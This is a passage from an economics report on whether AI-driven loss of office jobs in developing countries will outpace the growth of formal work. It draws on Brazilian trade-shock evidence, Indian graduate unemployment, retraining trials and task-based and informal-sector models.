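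Few people seem to have moved away. Workers from harder-hit regions were no more likely to hold formal jobs elsewhere later on, but the usual way of measuring migration may miss some moves. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2025) acknowledge in their research survey, *Globalization and inequality in Latin America*, that people choose where to live by comparing places. A study that looks only at the shock to their home region can therefore find no effect on population even when many people respond to shocks.

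More fundamentally, all these figures compare regions with each other. They show that harder-hit places fell behind for two decades, but not how many formal jobs Brazil as a whole lost, or whether it lost any. If cheaper imports weakened the currency and so helped exporters in less affected regions, those regions gained jobs, and the gap between regions is larger than the national loss.

Informal work probably kept some people from having no work at all. The survey by Dix-Carneiro and Kovak describes evidence that tariff cuts raised informal work less, and unemployment more, in regions where labour inspectors visited firms more often. Stricter enforcement is sometimes proposed as a way to make informal jobs formal, but during a shock it seems to leave some workers without a job. This argument applies only during shocks, because tax revenue and pensions depend on enforcement in normal years.

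### Places where new employers arrived

Mexico's experience was milder. Ben Yahmed and Bombarda (2017), in *Gender, Informal Employment and Trade Liberalization in Mexico*, matched tariffs from 1993 to 2001 with the labour force survey and found that, within an industry, tariff cuts made both men and women more likely to hold formal jobs. This conflicts less with the Brazilian result than it seems to, because a comparison within industries leaves out people who lost a factory job and now work in another industry, which was one of the main routes into informal work in Brazil.

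Competition from China is a closer comparison. Mexican towns that made the same goods as Chinese exporters lost many manufacturing jobs at first, and firms replaced some formal employees with outsourced or informal workers. The survey finds little of this damage left after twenty years, possibly because American carmakers, aerospace companies and medical-device firms were buying more from suppliers in the same towns. In Chile, César and Falcone (2024) compared 60 local labour markets and found that poverty tended to fall further where local industries' exports had grown faster between 2000 and 2006, although lower poverty need not mean more formal jobs.

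So recovery is possible, and in Mexico it may have come from outside demand that led formal firms to hire in the affected areas. The Mexican evidence gives no indication that displaced workers there were better educated or quicker to retrain than those in Brazil.

### After a mass layoff

Mass layoffs show more directly how losing a formal job affects people, because workers lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. In *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022) linked Brazilian employment records to records of criminal proceedings. Workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs became 23% more likely to commit crimes, and the increase was slightly smaller for sons who lived with them. The effect came entirely from young workers and those who had been in the job only a short time, and it did not vary with education or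 income.

Unemployment benefits completely offset the 23% increase in crime among workers who lost their jobs, but the increase returned as soon as the benefits ran out. This suggests that lack of cash and stress caused it more than free time did. Few workers commit crimes, so the absolute increase was small. But crime is one of the few harms that official registers record for people who have left formal work. Most others, such as unpaid rent, untreated illness or a daughter leaving school early, don't appear in them.

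Bhalotra, Britto and colleagues (2021), in *Job Displacement, Unemployment Benefits and Domestic Violence*, found that domestic violence rose after either men or women lost their jobs, and that unemployment benefits did not reduce it.

### Factories that stop hiring early

In most of today's rich countries, factories gave people leaving farming formal jobs that required little schooling. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), Dani Rodrik examined whether factories still do this, using data on 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. He estimated that manufacturing's share of jobs rises and then falls as a country grows richer, after allowing for population and lasting differences between countries. Before 1990 the share typically peaked at about 21%, at an income of roughly $11,000 per person in 1990 prices. After 1990 it peaked at about 19%, at roughly $4,300. Britain, by comparison,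 had around 45% of its workers in manufacturing before the First World War.

The peak share of factory employment has fallen only slightly, but countries now start losing factory jobs when they are about 40% as rich as earlier industrialisers were at the same stage. Latin America did worst, and Asian exporters largely avoided the decline. Rodrik's explanation fits what happened in Brazil. He argues that technical progress in rich countries and Asia made manufactured goods cheaper, and countries that opened to trade without being especially good at making them had to accept the lower prices. Most of the lost jobs had been held by workers with little schooling.

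Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets (2017), in *The Importance of Manufacturing in Economic Development*, replied that manufacturing's share of global employment had hardly changed since 1970. Factory jobs had become more concentrated in a small number of populous countries, above all China, so many other countries had a smaller share. This is a good answer to the claim that factories no longer employ many people, but it offers little reassurance to countries such as Brazil and South Africa, which cannot all increase their share of world manufacturing as China did.

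Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2023), in *A Manufacturing (Re)Naissance?*, assembled figures for 51 countries from 1990 to 2018 and found that manufacturing's share of jobs had been rising again in a number of Asian and sub-Saharan African countries. In Africa, though, much of the increase was in small unregistered firms, whose workers count as manufacturing employment but add nothing to J.

Most office workers would not have gone to a factory anyway, so manufacturing affects them mainly through N, the new seekers of formal work. When factories hire fewer school-leavers, more young people look for work in shops, hotels and offices, where they compete with displaced clerks. According to a summary published by the Center for Global Development, Rodrik now thinks manufacturing can no longer serve as a general route to formal work, although Vietnam, Bangladesh and parts of East Africa may still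 use it for another generation.

### Services instead of factories

Economists have proposed two kinds of service work as substitutes for manufacturing. One is office work for foreign customers, such as call centres, accounting and software. As in manufacturing, foreign demand can be very large relative to local incomes, so a small country can expand for years without running out of customers. But this work employs fairly few people, and they need a good deal of schooling. It is also some of the first work that AI is starting to take over, according to the Center for Global Development.

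The alternative is to raise productivity in services that already employ most people, such as shops, restaurants, care work and repairs. *Servicing Development* (Rodrik and Sandhu, 2024) collects examples of how governments might do this. The examples include encouraging large established firms to hire more, giving small firms access to training and other public help, giving workers digital tools that let them do more skilled tasks, and combining vocational courses with help such as childcare and job placement.

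Higher productivity in local services can reduce the number of workers they need. Suppose a chain of canteens employs 100 cooks, and better kitchens let each cook prepare 25% more meals. If the chain sells the same number of meals, it needs only 80 cooks. To keep all 100, it must sell 25% more, and a canteen in Fortaleza can't export its lunches. Lower prices will bring in some customers, but local services grow mainly when people nearby have more to spend. Rodrik therefore favours changes that make workers more useful without replacing them, but the policies for doing this are still largely untested at scale.

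Brazil's experience is also evidence against relying on local services to absorb displaced workers without help. Some former factory workers found formal service jobs, but far too few to make up for the factory jobs lost. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that formal services did not grow as a share of employment in the harder-hit regions. The 2014 draft shows a small increase just after the tariff cuts, but it had reversed a decade later, presumably because laid-off factory workers spent less locally. Better-run services might have done more, but when a shock cuts local spending, services shrink as displaced workers start looking for jobs.

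Care work abroad avoids this limit, since the customers are elsewhere, but how well it has worked depends heavily on the host country's rules. Since 2008 Japan has admitted nurses and care workers from the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam under special agreements, but only a few thousand have come. About 7% of the nurse candidates have passed the licensing examination, which is in Japanese. Germany eased its language and qualification rules in 2023 and 2024 and issued about 200,000 work visas in the first year, the Center for Global Development reports. Former bank clerks from Manila could retrain as care workers, but they would often have to live apart from their families.

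### Insurance that ends with the job

Most social insurance in middle-income countries depends on having a formal employer. The employer and employee both pay monthly contributions based on the wage, which entitle the employee to a pension, sick pay or unemployment benefit. A market trader has no employer to pay half the contribution and no payslip to prove what she earns, so she usually pays nothing and has no cover. The World Bank estimates that in many low- and middle-income countries 60 to 80% of workers are outside formal social insurance. Worldwide, 37% of informal workers contribute to at least one scheme, compared with 70% of formal workers.

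Funding insurance through payroll contributions can also reduce the number of formal jobs. If contributions add 30% to the wage, a shop that can spend 4,000 pesos a month on an assistant can pay her about 3,080. If it hired her informally for 3,500, both would have more cash, and she might prefer that unless she places a high value on a pension she may never collect. The Center for Global Development argues that employers respond by hiring informally or not hiring at all, and proposes funding health cover, pensions and unemployment support from general taxes instead. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because workers who trust the system will accept lower pay in return for good benefits. The Center also notes that informal firms rarely register even when registration becomes cheaper.

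Workers get even less help finding new work. On average, labour market programmes such as training and job placement reach about 5% of the population and receive 0.25% of GDP, according to the World Bank. Some countries have made insurance less dependent on the employer. Chile combines individual savings accounts with a common fund, so workers keep their unemployment cover when they change jobs. Rwanda's EjoHeza savings scheme lets anyone pay in by mobile phone, with no minimum, and took five years to reach three million savers. The World Bank concludes that such systems take years to build, and a country that starts after the dismissals begin will probably finish too late to help the first people affected.

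### From factories to offices

A tariff cut first hurts a region's industries that compete with imports, then local workers, such as barbers, whose customers depend on those industries' wages. AI instead affects workers according to the tasks they do, wherever they live. Clerks in São Paulo, Recife and Curitiba would be affected in the same year, while bricklayers in those cities would not. Moving to another city would therefore help a clerk less than it could have helped a textile worker from Colatina who was willing to move. But a clerk in a large city may find another kind of formal job without moving, because hospitals, schools, shops and ministries there also employ people.

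The mechanism that made Brazil's losses grow may also be weaker with AI. Imports drove factories out of business, and their capital went elsewhere. A bank that replaces clerks with software normally stays open and may become more profitable. It still needs guards, cleaners and a few staff to handle complaints, although its former clerks will spend less at local businesses. But Brazil finished cutting tariffs in 1995, which gave workers and firms a fixed situation to adjust to, while AI systems are still improving. A clerk who retrains for a safer office job may find three years later that software can do that one too.

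Earlier changes in office work did much less damage than people feared. The Center for Global Development notes that the number of US bank tellers was still rising two decades after cash machines arrived, and that forecasts of 30 to 40 million American service jobs at risk from offshoring proved greatly exaggerated. These cases are a good reason not to count every exposed job as lost, but they are a weaker guide to what will happen in Brazil or India. A cash machine does one part of a teller's job, whereas current AI can do many parts of many office jobs. Tellers who left their jobs were also looking for work in a country where most jobs are formal.

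## Whether schooling and retraining lead to formal jobs: surveys and field trials

After Brazil's tariff cuts, workers with a high-school diploma lost formal work much as other workers did. Millions of young people already have the degrees or trade skills that displaced clerks might acquire to get back into formal jobs. They are looking for the same jobs, so their experience is a rough guide to what those clerks can expect.

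### Graduates without work

India's National Statistics Office put unemployment at 3.1% of the labour force in its *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026). Among people aged 15 to 29, the rate was 9.9% overall and 13.6% in cities. Unemployment was also higher among people with more schooling, at 6.5% for those who had at least finished secondary school, about twice the national rate.

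These rates are based on what people did over the previous year. The office's monthly rates are based on the past seven days and are higher. For example, The Week's *Around 14 per cent of India’s youth is unemployed* (2025) reports a monthly unemployment rate of 13.8% for young people in April 2025. EconoTimes' *India’s October Jobless Rate Falls to 4.9%, Below Poll Forecast* (2026) reports a monthly rate of 4.9% for the whole labour force in October 2026.

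Unemployment rates for young graduates are far higher. *State of Working India 2026*, a report from Azim Premji University, found that nearly 40% of Indian graduates under 25 were unemployed in 2023, according to The Wire. It also found that graduate unemployment had stayed between 35 and 40% since 1983, so AI did not cause it. But the number of graduates has grown, and they made up 67% of India's unemployed young people in 2023, up from 46% in 2017, according to Rediff's article on the same study, *SCARY! India's Graduates Face Job Crunch* (2026).

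| Country and date | Group | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | aged 15 to 29 | 9.9% |
| India, 2023 | graduates under 25 | nearly 40% |
| India, 2023 | graduates aged 25 to 29 | 20% |
| China, June 2023 | young people in cities | over 20% |
| South Africa, early 2025 | aged 15 to 34 | about 46% |
| South Africa, early 2025 | graduates of all ages | about 12% |

China's government stopped publishing its youth rate after June 2023 and later replaced it with one that leaves out students, so more recent Chinese figures are lower partly for that reason. In South Africa a degree clearly helps, since about a third of the whole labour force is unemployed. India is closer to the usual pattern in poorer countries. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than a fifth of people under 30 with post-secondary qualifications are unemployed, a much higher rate than among those with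 only basic education, according to the World Bank's *Will Generative AI make good jobs harder to find?*

Unemployment rates also leave out graduates who have stopped looking for work. *Graduate Employment Rises, But Job Seekers Fall* (Mampatta, 2026) uses a household survey by the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy (CMIE), a private firm, and reports that only 52.3% of Indian graduates were working or looking for work in September 2026, the lowest share since at least October 2021. Over three years the number of graduates grew by 28.6% and the number with work by 26.8%, but salaried jobs grew by only 11.9%. The number of graduates looking for a job fell by more than 3 million in a year. Mampatta suggests that slow growth in salaried jobs may have discouraged them from looking. Some may instead have gone on to further study.

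### Too few jobs, weak skills or waiting

Many unemployed graduates are waiting for a better job. Dugar and Susanthika (2026), in *How to Read India's Latest Unemployment Rate?*, call unemployment "something of a luxury", because people without savings have to take whatever work there is, while graduates whose parents can support them can hold out. Employment data fit this explanation. The graduate unemployment rate halves between the early and late twenties, and 79% of Indian men whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree have work, compared with 77% of all men.

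Some people are waiting for a government job, which offers security and often better pay than a private firm. The economist Kunal Mangal studied Tamil Nadu, where the state froze most of its recruitment between 2001 and 2006. Applicants spent more time studying for the recruitment exams rather than turning to private work, even though few posts were available. A decade later, the age groups most affected were earning less. The prospect of a job abroad can keep people waiting in the same way.

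Half of young Indian men with degrees who report being unemployed find work within a year, but only 7% get a permanent salaried job, according to The Wire. Rediff gives nearly the same figure as the share of all graduates who have permanent salaried jobs. The Wire's version is more plausible, because nearly a quarter of all Indian workers have regular salaried jobs and the share among graduates is unlikely to be so much lower.

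Employers blame weak skills. Dugar and Susanthika point out that only 5% of Indians aged 15 to 29 have received or are receiving formal vocational training, and argue that employers can struggle to find suitable candidates even while graduates lack jobs. This is probably true of some occupations, but if skilled people were scarce in general, employers would be bidding up their pay. Average pay for men in regular salaried work rose by 5.8% in 2025, to 24,217 rupees a month, while the earnings of self-employed men rose by 6.0%. This comparison is crude, because the salaried group includes drivers and guards as well as accountants, but it shows no sign of a general shortage.

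Finance, information technology and professional services, the industries that graduates most often hope to enter, provide no more than 3% of jobs in India and the Philippines, according to the World Bank, even though both countries are known for exporting such services. India has about 616 million workers, so these industries employ at most about 18 million of them. CMIE estimates that about 100 million Indian graduates have work, so the great majority must work in other industries. In Mexico, Türkiye, Vietnam and the Philippines, these industries' share of employment has stopped growing in recent years.

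Jobs can be scarce even where few people count as unemployed. *Labor rationing*, published in the *American Economic Review*, reports an experiment with casual labourers that hired about a quarter of the labour force in a number of Indian local labour markets for month-long jobs elsewhere. In busy months, wages rose and local employment fell because employers needed the missing workers. In slack months, neither changed, because people who had been unable to find work took the vacant places. Village labourers are not graduates, so this is only indirect evidence about office jobs. Still, a lack of jobs seems to be the main problem in India. It appears as unemployment among graduates because they can wait for a job, and as poorly paid informal work among people who can't afford to wait.

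### The job ladder

In the growth equation, pay falls until every graduate has a job, but minimum wages, union agreements and government pay scales often hold formal pay up. Some firms also pay more than they have to, to attract and keep better workers. They then have more applicants than vacancies and need another way to choose between them.

In Bhagwati and Srinivasan's model, from *Education in a "Job Ladder" Model and the Fairness-in-Hiring Rule* (1977), wages are fixed, and when too many people apply, employers hire the more educated first because that seems fair. Suppose a town has 1,000 young people and 300 clerical jobs that pay 20,000 rupees a month. Everyone else does informal work for 8,000. Anyone who has finished secondary school can do the clerical work, and a degree does not make them better at it. Spread over a working life, a degree costs 4,000 rupees a month.

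When the town has 200 graduates, all of them get clerical jobs. The 800 school-leavers compete for the remaining 100, so each has a one-in-eight chance of getting one, and they earn 9,500 rupees a month on average. A degree raises average pay by 10,500 rupees a month, far more than it costs, so more people enrol.

| Graduates in the town | Graduate's chance of a clerical job | School-leaver's chance | Monthly gain from a degree, before its cost (rupees) | Town's monthly income after paying for degrees (million rupees) |
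|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 12.5% | 10,500 | 10.8 |
| 300 | 100% | 0% | 12,000 | 10.4 |
| 600 | 50% | 0% | 6,000 | 9.2 |
| 900 | 33% | 0% | 4,000 | 8.0 |

When the number of graduates rises from 200 to 300, a degree becomes more valuable to each student, because school-leavers can no longer get clerical jobs. Enrolment then grows until the gain from a degree only just covers its cost, at 900 graduates. The town still has 300 clerks and produces the same output, but 600 graduates do informal work. Each student's choice was sensible, yet together they spent 3.6 million rupees a month on degrees that added nothing to output.

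If AI takes over 100 of the clerical jobs, a graduate's chance of getting one of the remaining jobs falls from 33% to 22%, and a degree does not pay for itself again until enrolment falls to 600. A retrained clerk who returns to the front of the queue pushes someone else further back.

The model leaves out anything useful that students learn. Its creators thought it relevant to liberal arts degrees in poor countries, but it would describe nursing badly. They contrasted it with human capital theory, in which a degree makes a better clerk, and with screening theories, in which employers use degrees to identify people who were already able. Graduates earn more than school-leavers in all of these theories, so a wage survey can't easily show which one is right. Indonesia's school building is evidence against the extreme version of the model, because formal work there expanded as more people finished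 primary school. But in India, the number of graduates has recently grown more than twice as fast as the number of salaried jobs, which is close to the conditions in which the model applies.

### Jobs that keep girls in school

Parents also respond to the jobs they think their children can get. Jensen (2012), in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?*, tested this with jobs in business process outsourcing (BPO), where workers do tasks such as answering calls and processing claims for other companies, often abroad. In 2003 Indian outsourcing was growing by 30 to 40% a year, and starting pay was about twice what people with similar schooling earned elsewhere. Yet nobody in the rural households Jensen's team surveyed outside Delhi worked in the industry.

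Jensen hired eight recruiters from Delhi and sent them to 80 villages chosen at random out of 160. Once a year for three years, a recruiter held a four-to-six-hour session for women in each village. The recruiter named firms that were hiring, explained how to apply, ran mock interviews and assessed the women's English. Between visits, any woman could ask for more help for free.

By late 2006, women aged 18 to 24 in these villages were 4.6 percentage points more likely to work in outsourcing than women in the other villages, where almost none did. Only about 28% of women that age had enough schooling to qualify, so the visits put roughly one in six eligible women into such a job. Women that age in these villages were only 2.4 points more likely to do any paid work outside the home, which suggests that about half of the new outsourcing workers would have had another paid job anyway.

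The effect on children was larger. Girls aged 6 to 17 were 5 percentage points more likely to be in school, according to *Improving Labor Market Opportunities to Increase Women's Employment and Education in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials. This closed about 60% of the enrolment gap between girls and boys. Most of these girls were too young to apply, so their parents were responding to jobs their daughters might get years later. Boys, whom the recruiters did not help, were no more likely to be in school. Young women were also more likely to pay for computer or English courses, and 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to marry or have a child during the three years.

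The recruiters visited randomly chosen villages, so these differences are hard to attribute to anything but the visits. But the villages were closer to a big city and had better infrastructure than most in India, and Jensen warns against applying the results to all of rural India.

Oster and Steinberg (2013), in *Do IT service centers promote school enrollment?*, studied openings of service centres outside India's main technology cities. They compared the same schools before and after a centre opened nearby, and found that the number of children enrolled in primary school rose by 5%. The rise occurred in English-language schools and only within a few kilometres of the centre. Neither population growth nor higher local incomes explained it. Their survey evidence suggests that people further away had not heard much about the jobs. Chicago Booth, a business school, quotes their conclusion that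 governments should tell students what schooling can earn them.

Factory and building jobs that need little schooling can give children a reason to leave school. David Atkin found that when export factories in Mexico expanded between 1986 and 2000, about one student left school at grade 9, instead of staying to grade 12, for every 25 jobs created. Office work gives children a reason to stay, so if AI removes mainly office jobs, children may get less schooling, which would weaken the human capital strategy.

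No trial has tested this loss directly, and the reaction could be smaller than the one Jensen measured. His recruiters told families about an industry they had never considered, whereas a family whose daughter hopes to be a clerk may turn to teaching or nursing instead. News of closures may also spread slowly, as news of openings did. The harm depends on which schooling people give up. In the job-ladder town, having fewer surplus degrees saves money, but a girl who leaves school at 12 because the call centre has closed loses skills that would have been useful to her even without a formal job.

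### What retraining achieves

Trials of adult training mostly find small gains. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), a review by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, found that offering people vocational training raised their chance of having a job by about 2.3 percentage points on average. At that rate, a government has to offer about 43 places to get one extra person into work. If each place costs $1,000, each extra job costs about $43,000. McKenzie's estimates range from about $17,000 to $60,000.

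The gains are small partly because many people in the comparison groups found jobs without any help. McKenzie concluded that job markets in developing-country cities work better than governments usually assume, so training has fewer obstacles to remove. Carranza and McKenzie reviewed a newer set of trials in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2024. They were more hopeful about well-designed programmes, such as those that prepare people for a specific sector, but typical effects were still small.

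A strong training programme can raise both employment and earnings, as it did in a Ugandan trial reported in *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020). The trial followed 1,700 young workers and 1,500 firms for four years. It offered some workers six months of vocational training in trades such as plumbing and motor repair, and offered firms a wage subsidy to train others on the job. Vocational training raised employment by 21%, or about 9 percentage points, and earnings by 34%. Training inside firms raised employment by 14% and earnings by 20%. Vocational trainees found new jobs more easily after losing one because they had certified skills that they could take to another employer, which Becker called general rather than firm-specific training.

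The vocational course cost about $470 per trainee, or roughly $5,000 for each extra person in work, a small fraction of the usual figure. But the trainees were poor young people learning manual trades, and the firms were small. A 45-year-old insurance clerk who retrains as a plumber starts again at entry level, and a job in a three-person workshop is often informal. The trial is strong evidence that practical training can raise earnings, but much weaker evidence that it helps displaced white-collar workers return to formal jobs with pensions.

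A person who gets a job after training may have taken one that would have gone to someone else. Jensen thought it unlikely that his recruits had displaced women in the comparison villages, because so many women compete for outsourcing jobs. He expected anyone who lost out to be in the cities, outside his sample. According to J-PAL, the visits created no new jobs. The village women may therefore have taken jobs from young women in Delhi, unless easier recruiting also led firms to expand.

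Crépon, Duflo and colleagues measured such losses in France, in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They varied the share of young educated job seekers who received help finding work in each of 235 areas, so they could compare people who got no help with similar people in areas where nobody was helped. The people they helped were more likely to find stable jobs for a while, but partly because they took jobs the others would have found, and these losses were worse where jobs were scarce. France is a rich country, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a city where applicants outnumber formal vacancies. In the test D + N > J, training matters mainly if it raises J, for instance by supplying skills that a firm needs to expand.

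Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, recommend more vocational training and lifelong upskilling as one of four responses to AI in developing economies, alongside better internet access, social protection and the registration of informal work. The trials support more training only when courses are carefully designed and linked to real vacancies. According to the World Bank, employers or the learners themselves fund most mid-career training, so a clerk who is dismissed also loses one of the two likely sources of funding for retraining.

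### Learning with AI tutors

AI might make retraining quicker and cheaper by giving each learner a tutor. The World Bank summarises randomised trials of AI tutoring in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, where 30 sessions raised test scores by 0.12 standard deviations on average. The Bank equates this gain with at least 0.56 years of schooling. Some of the largest gains were in developing countries, at 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics in Ghana and 0.31 from a chatbot programme in Nigeria.

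These averages are less reliable than they appear because more than half of the individual results come from two American programmes. The World Bank also warns that published pilots may overstate the true effect, since small trials are more likely to be published if they succeed. The tutors worked best alongside teachers. When students had unrestricted access to AI, many used it to complete practice exercises without learning the material.

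The learners were mostly schoolchildren, and the researchers measured test scores, so the trials provide little evidence on whether an adult would find a job. Faster learning would still make training cheaper. If an AI tutor cut the price of a course from $1,000 to $200 and the course still raised employment by 2.3 points, each extra job would cost about $8,700 instead of $43,000, though the number of vacancies would be the same. AI tutors would also most easily teach the written and numerical skills that employers can increasingly get from AI itself.

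Language courses for work abroad, such as nursing in Japan, look more promising because the vacancies already exist. In an American trial, AI tutoring raised children's knowledge of the vocabulary they were taught by 0.55 standard deviations but barely improved their reading comprehension. Nurses need both vocabulary and comprehension, so AI tutoring would probably have to supplement a human teacher.

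AI can also help students choose a course. The World Bank reports that a chatbot advising applicants on college programmes in Chile raised the number who went to college by 44%. Such advice could steer an 18-year-old away from payroll administration, but it would have to draw on good information about which occupations will still be hiring in four years, and nobody has very reliable information about that.

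### Years of study and months of notice

An ordinary bachelor's degree in India takes three years, and students usually choose their subject at 17 or 18. An insurer that installs software to process claims can, in the same month, stop replacing clerks who leave, and can close a department within a year. Suppose 100,000 students a year start commerce degrees hoping for clerical work, and employers stop hiring clerks. Even if nobody enrols after that, 300,000 students are already partway through and will graduate over the next three years.

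Training does not always slow absorption. Jensen's recruits already had enough schooling, and because outsourcing firms were growing fast, many needed only a few hours of advice to get hired. The Ugandan trainees needed six months of training. Long courses delay absorption mainly when the growing occupations, such as nursing and teaching, require a licence or a degree.

A displaced worker's decision to retrain depends heavily on the chance of getting a job afterwards. In 2025 Indian women in regular salaried work earned an average of 18,353 rupees a month, and self-employed women earned 6,374. A woman who gives up self-employment for a three-year degree forgoes about 229,000 rupees. If she then gets a salaried job at the average wage, the extra 12,000 a month covers that loss in 19 months, ignoring fees. If only one in ten such women gets a salaried job, the average gain takes 16 years to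 cover the lost earnings. A woman of 22 might reasonably take that risk, but one who starts the course at 45 would be 64 by then. The raw gap in earnings also exaggerates what a degree would gain her, since self-employed women work fewer hours and have less schooling on average.

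## Economic models of AI where much work is informal

Retraining does the most good when it adds to the number of formal jobs, but AI itself could raise or lower that number. A bank that saves money on clerks might lend more and open branches, or it might employ fewer people. Economists use models, which are simplified economies written as equations, to work out the conditions under which formal work would grow or shrink, but they cannot use them to predict how many jobs Mexico will lose.

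### Tasks that machines take and tasks that people gain

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks. Making and selling a shirt, for example, involves tasks such as design, weaving, accounting and marketing, and firms can give each one to workers or to machines and software. The model orders tasks from 0 to 1, starting with those that suit machines best. In its simplest version, if machines do everything up to 0.4 and people do the rest, workers receive 60% of output.

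When AI takes over some of people's tasks, the dividing line moves to, say, 0.43, and workers' share of output falls to 57%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Automation also lowers firms' costs, so they produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do, which is the productivity effect. In the reinstatement effect, new kinds of work appear, as computer security did once offices had computers, and workers' share of output rises again if people do the new tasks better than machines.

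Total pay is output multiplied by workers' share of it. Suppose a country's output is 100, of which workers receive 60. AI then cuts their share from 0.60 to 0.57 and raises output by 2%, to 102. Total pay is now 0.57 × 102 = 58.1, a fall of about 3%. If workers' share stayed at 0.57, output would have to rise by 5.3% to restore total pay. If output rose by only 2%, new tasks would have to lift workers' share to 0.588, recovering 1.8 of the 3 percentage points lost.

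Acemoglu and Restrepo don't model how a fall in total pay divides between lower wages and fewer jobs. Where minimum wages and union agreements hold up formal wages, most of the fall would probably come from job losses. In a country with 27 million formal workers, about as many as Mexico has, a 3.1% fall in jobs would mean losing roughly 840,000, equal to eight years of formal job growth at Mexico's recent rate.

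The productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves, and in poorer countries it often saves less. Suppose software costs $200 a month for each claims clerk it replaces. An insurer in New York that pays a clerk $4,000 a month saves $3,800, while one in Manila that pays $400 saves $200. Each country loses one job, but the Manila insurer has far less money to cut prices or expand. Low wages also delay displacement, because the Manila insurer would have no reason to buy the software if it cost $400 a month.

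Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that replace workers without saving much "so-so technologies". Their example in 2019 was automated customer service, which was generally poor at the time. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the savings should be larger, but it can also take over more tasks.

### How fast new work has appeared

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation in the United States cut labour demand by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation cut it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs could not explain, so a fall with another cause, such as weaker unions, would count as automation. But the estimates do line up with separate measures of automation and new tasks. At the 1947–1987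 rate, new tasks would take more than six years to make up the 3.1% lost in the example above, even if no other automation happened in the meantime.

Growth in other industries can help too. Between about 1850 and 1870, machinery cut labour's share of American farm output from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour still rose overall, partly because the economy was shifting towards industry, where labour received a larger share (47% in 1850 and 55% by 1890). A country whose factories stop hiring early can rely less on this kind of growth.

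The results of newer simulations depend just as heavily on how quickly new tasks appear. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of output settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance automation. The simulation assumes the rate at which new tasks appear, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

### Cheaper AI in a half-informal economy

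The task model has only one kind of employment. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, modelled a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal. Formal firms use physical capital, workers and imported AI, and sell goods at world prices. Informal businesses use only labour and sell things such as haircuts and cooked meals to people nearby. Because they have little equipment, each extra worker adds less than the one before. Doubling informal work raises informal output by only 57%.

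The key number is the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal labour, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other. If it is 1.5, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to wages leads firms to use 1.5% more AI per worker, so workers' share of combined spending on AI and wages shrinks. If it is 0.8, firms use only 0.8% more AI per worker, and workers' share grows. If it is 1, the share stays the same.

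Montes-Rojas and colleagues took most of their other parameter values from earlier research. Physical capital receives 40% of formal output, AI has a weight of 0.1 in the mix of AI and labour, and formal goods have a weight of 0.4 in what households buy. They then simulated a 1% fall in the world price of AI, about half of which wears off within two years, and added up the changes over five years.

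| Total change over 20 quarters, in thousandths | Elasticity 1.5 (AI mostly replaces formal workers) | Elasticity 0.8 (AI mostly complements them) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Formal work shrinks in one case and grows in the other, but the changes are tiny. If these figures are proportions, a loss of 0.1 thousandths in a country with 27 million formal workers equals 2,700 workers for one quarter, or an average of about 135 jobs over the five years. The price of AI has permanently fallen by much more than 1%. But even a fall 50 times as large would remove only about 7,000 jobs if the effect grew in proportion, though a model solved for small changes is a poor guide to large ones.

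With an elasticity of 1.5, informal employment grows five or six times as much as formal employment falls, so displaced workers can explain only part of the increase. Most of it must come from people working more in response to higher wages. Wages rise because cheaper AI makes the country richer and people spend some of the extra income on informal services, which raises the price of those services.

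The two cases also differ in AI's share of spending. Solving the model's wage equation with the published numbers puts AI at about 5% of joint spending on AI and labour when the elasticity is 1.5, and about 13% when it is 0.8. The same 1% price cut therefore saves firms more than twice as much when the elasticity is 0.8 (the table's second column). Some of the larger gain in that column comes from AI's larger share of costs rather than from AI and workers complementing each other.

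In the main version of the model, formal employment shrinks only when the elasticity exceeds about 1.35, rather than 1, because cheaper AI also leads formal firms to invest and produce more. The threshold rises to about 1.88 if consumers readily switch between formal and informal goods. If they want the two in fairly fixed proportions, formal employment falls even at an elasticity of 0.8. People who buy more formal goods then also want more informal services such as haircuts and cooked meals, and the informal businesses supplying them draw workers away from formal firms.

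### Workers who move at once

Nobody in this model is unemployed, whereas in Brazil many people spent years without work after the tariff cuts. Workers in the model move instantly between formal and informal jobs and earn the same in both. One household represents the whole population, doing all the work and owning all the firms, so a clerk's lost salary and a shareholder's extra profit are part of the same income. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore cannot show who gains and who loses.

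*AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that most models of technology and jobs compare the economy before a change with the economy after it has fully adjusted. These models leave out spells of unemployment, skills that don't match the vacancies, and wages that don't fall. Whether displacement outpaces absorption depends largely on what happens during the adjustment.

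The model is probably too optimistic about demand as well. Its formal firms can sell any amount at the world price, which is reasonable for a car factory but not for a bank in Guadalajara that lends to local families. When AI cuts the bank's costs, the bank can expand only as far as those families want to borrow more. Many office workers work for banks, ministries and insurers that serve local demand, so their jobs may start to disappear at an elasticity well below 1.35.

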